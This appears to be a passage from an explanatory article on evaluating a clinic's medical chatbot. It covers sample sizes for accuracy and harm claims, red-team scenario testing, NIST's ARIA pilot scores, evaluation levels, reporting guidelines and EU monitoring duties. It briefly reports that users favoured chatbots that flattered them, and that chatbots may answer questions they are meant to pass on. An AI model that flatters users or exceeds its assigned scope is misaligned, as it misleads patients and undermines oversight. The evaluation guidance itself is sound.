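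A follow-up can find problems that appear only after people act. In the ARIA pilot, NIST asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, and why. Their answers are more informative than a satisfaction rating, but people don't always do what they intend. The clinic could phone a parent a week later and ask how much medicine the child took. It should compare that dose with the guidelines instead of asking whether the child got better.

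The clinic should also report how many people didn't respond. If 100 patients use the chatbot, 40 return the questionnaire and 34 of those are satisfied, satisfaction is usually reported as 85%. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 34% to 94%. Phoning a random 15 of the other 60 would narrow that range a lot, provided most of them answer. If nine of the 15 are satisfied (60%), the best estimate for all 100 is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60%, or 70%.

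These results apply only to the version people tested, so the clinic should record the model's name, version and date with every result, ask its supplier for notice of changes, and rerun a private set of questions after each change. Changing the chatbot's instructions or the documents it searches can matter as much as switching to a new model.

### Which claims need which evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence that would reasonably support each of four common claims. The numbers apply only if participants and questions resemble those in the real service.

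| Claim | Least evidence | What falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "People can complete tasks" | 30 people work alone on tasks with known answers. At least 21 succeed (for "most people can") or 29 (for "at least 80% can") | A high usability score |
| "Answers are at least 90% correct" | Qualified assessors mark answers to 385 independently sampled questions and find at least 359 correct | Users who rate the answers as accurate |
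| "Serious harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000" | Assessors who would recognise harm read 3,000 independently sampled answers and find none that is seriously harmful | A month without complaints, or a red team that finds nothing |
| "Version B is better than A" | Random assignment and one important outcome, chosen beforehand. About 200 people per version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in correct decisions | Higher approval after an update |

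The 385 comes from the usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385

This estimates an accuracy of 90% to within three points. But a result of exactly 90% wouldn't show that accuracy is *at least* 90%, because the true figure could plausibly be 87%. To show that, the whole confidence interval has to be above 90%, which takes 359 correct answers, or 93%. A chatbot would pass this test about 95% of the time if its true accuracy were 95%, and about 2% of the time if it were 90%.

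### The clinic's study, redesigned

The clinic starts by observing patients in three rounds of five, and between rounds it fixes the problems it has found. It includes parents, older people who take several medicines, and people whose first language isn't English. If a problem affects one patient in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the fifteen will run into it. The clinic doesn't report a satisfaction rate from these rounds.

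To measure accuracy, the clinic collects questions that patients asked by phone or email in an ordinary month and picks 385 at random, with no more than one per patient. With ten questions per patient and the clustering assumed earlier, it would need 1,078 questions from 108 people for the same precision. The pharmacist marks the chatbot's answers, which takes about 19 hours at three minutes each, and a second assessor marks a random 100 to check that the two agree. People may phrase questions differently when they type to a chatbot, so the clinic should repeat the exercise with real conversations after launch.

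The clinic tests for dangerous answers separately. A pharmacist, a nurse and someone from outside the clinic write 60 risky scenarios involving topics such as children's doses, pregnancy, chest pain and stopping a medicine. In half of them, the imagined patient argues with the chatbot's first answer. The clinic runs each scenario ten times. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one run out of five, ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it, compared with 20% for a single run.

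One dangerous answer delays the launch until the clinic has fixed the fault and rerun all 60 situations. The report lists the faults without turning them into a rate of harm. It should also include how hard the testers tried. NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had attempted, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether it was obvious when one succeeded.

After launch, an assessor reads 250 random answers a month, which takes about 12 hours. If none is seriously harmful, after a year the clinic will have the 3,000 answers it needs to claim that serious harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000. If one is harmful, it will need about 4,750 answers in total, with no second case, to make the same claim. It also has to restart the count whenever the model changes in a way that could affect safety. Staff separately read every conversation about children's doses or self-harm,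 and keep a record of phone calls and complaints about the chatbot. The clinic names someone who can switch the chatbot off without waiting for a meeting.

The manager could then replace "the chatbot works" with more specific claims: "Assessors found 362 of 385 answers correct (94%, with a confidence interval of 91% to 96%). We fixed four dangerous faults before launch. We don't yet know whether serious harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000." These figures are invented, but in a real report a reader could check each claim against its evidence.

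If the clinic also wants to claim that patients make better decisions with the chatbot than with a search engine, it needs a trial. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 75% would take about 150 people in each group, so clinics that use the same chatbot might do better to run the trial together.

### If there is almost no money

A small charity should first have a qualified person read the chatbot answers it already has, which is a much better use of time than writing a satisfaction survey. Reading 120 answers at two minutes each takes four hours, and one dangerous answer could be reason enough to stop using the chatbot.

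Next, it should write about 50 questions with agreed answers. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends a similar minimum of 30 to 50 examples of varied user interactions, along with expert review of the responses, at least one measure of safety, and a pass mark set before launch. If 45 of 50 answers are correct, the confidence interval for the chatbot's accuracy is 79% to 96%. A test of this size can therefore identify a bad chatbot, but it can't confirm 90% accuracy. The charity can rerun the same questions in an afternoon whenever its supplier changes the model.

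The organization running the chatbot should then watch five people use it and ask each what they would do next. If the organization can't afford evidence about medical advice, it can limit the chatbot to opening hours and appointments and pass questions about medicines to a person. It should test that limit too, because a chatbot may answer questions it is supposed to pass on.

A charity at this stage shouldn't feel obliged to run a trial. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social programmes, advises funders in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* to match their requirements to how developed the product is and not to ask for impact evaluations too early.

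### ARIA's combined tests

NIST's ARIA programme combines user testing with red-teaming and expert annotation. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei and colleagues. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team calculated overall risk scores for three of these applications, using the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers and expert annotations of 196 sessions. Where the team had both users' opinions and experts' annotations for a type of test, it averaged the two scores. It then used the worst score from the three types of test as the application's overall score.

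| Application | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall risk (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

A different type of test gave the worst score for each application, so a team that ran only one type would have underestimated the risk of at least two of the three applications. Using the worst score also prevents good results in one test from hiding bad ones in another. If the team had averaged the three tests, the meal planner would have scored 4.2 instead of 6.3.

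The meal planner's 6.3 may be the worst score partly by chance, because it came from a small sample of prepared prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the experts saw, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. The scores also have no margins of error, so the researchers warn against using them to rank models.

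*Reality Check* (2025) says field testing is also less prone to leaks than a benchmark, because the varied prompts of thousands of testers are hard to anticipate. The pilot had only 19 field testers. Greenberg and colleagues leave formal validation of the scoring method to future work, so it isn't yet known whether a low score predicts less harm in use. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme isn't designed for oversight or certification, and a supplier shouldn't present a good ARIA result as approval.

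Organisations can still use the approach themselves. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. It has also drafted the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for building tailored evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October as the deadline for comments.

### The Agency Fund's four levels

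The Agency Fund, which supports social programmes, first developed the four levels of evaluation in the Center for Global Development's playbook.

| Level | Question | Part of the minimum evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30–50 test items, expert review and a preset pass mark |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Records of first and repeated use, and an A/B test of improvements |
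| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One measure of behaviour, a short self-report and an early warning of harm |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | A comparison group and a fixed version, or a few known ones |

The clinic's original survey would contribute only a short self-report at level 3. According to the playbook, people can use a product heavily without changing their behaviour. For example, someone might consult a chatbot about food every day and still eat the same meals. Level 2 needs particular care with chatbots because people in the experiments on flattery were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side.

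Thirty experts agreed on the playbook's practices, which is a reasonable basis for advice but doesn't show that projects that follow them produce better results. Evidence on the programmes themselves is also limited. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* describes completed studies of AI's social impact as "still scarce".

### Reporting guidelines

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHART, a list of what researchers should disclose so that readers can judge a study. It has 12 items divided into 39 parts. Under CHART, researchers should name the model and version, give the dates and full prompts, define the reference standard, explain the sample size, say whether assessors knew which chatbot they were marking, and report harmful or misleading answers. Of 137 earlier studies, fewer than 40% reported basic details such as when the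 researchers had questioned the chatbot or how many chat sessions they had used.

CHART covers studies in which researchers question a chatbot and assess its answers, but not randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. It isn't designed to judge quality, so a study could follow CHART perfectly and still be too small to show anything useful. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved after earlier guidelines, and they hope that better methods will follow. That is plausible, but better reporting doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients are injured.

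DECIDE-AI is closer to a user test because it covers the first live use of AI systems that support medical decisions. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and 151 experts helped develop it. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended patients and users, current standard practice, and how the system will fit into care. A chatbot that patients use at home falls slightly outside the checklist's intended scope, but the clinic could use these items to plan its study. Like CHART, DECIDE-AI can help readers recognise a weak test, but it doesn't make the chatbot safer.

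### Monitoring duties in the EU

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Systems used for emergency triage of patients are high-risk under the Act, but a chatbot that only gives opening hours probably isn't.

The amending regulation that changed the timetable came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the main high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

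Some of those rules define which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the duty reduces harm.
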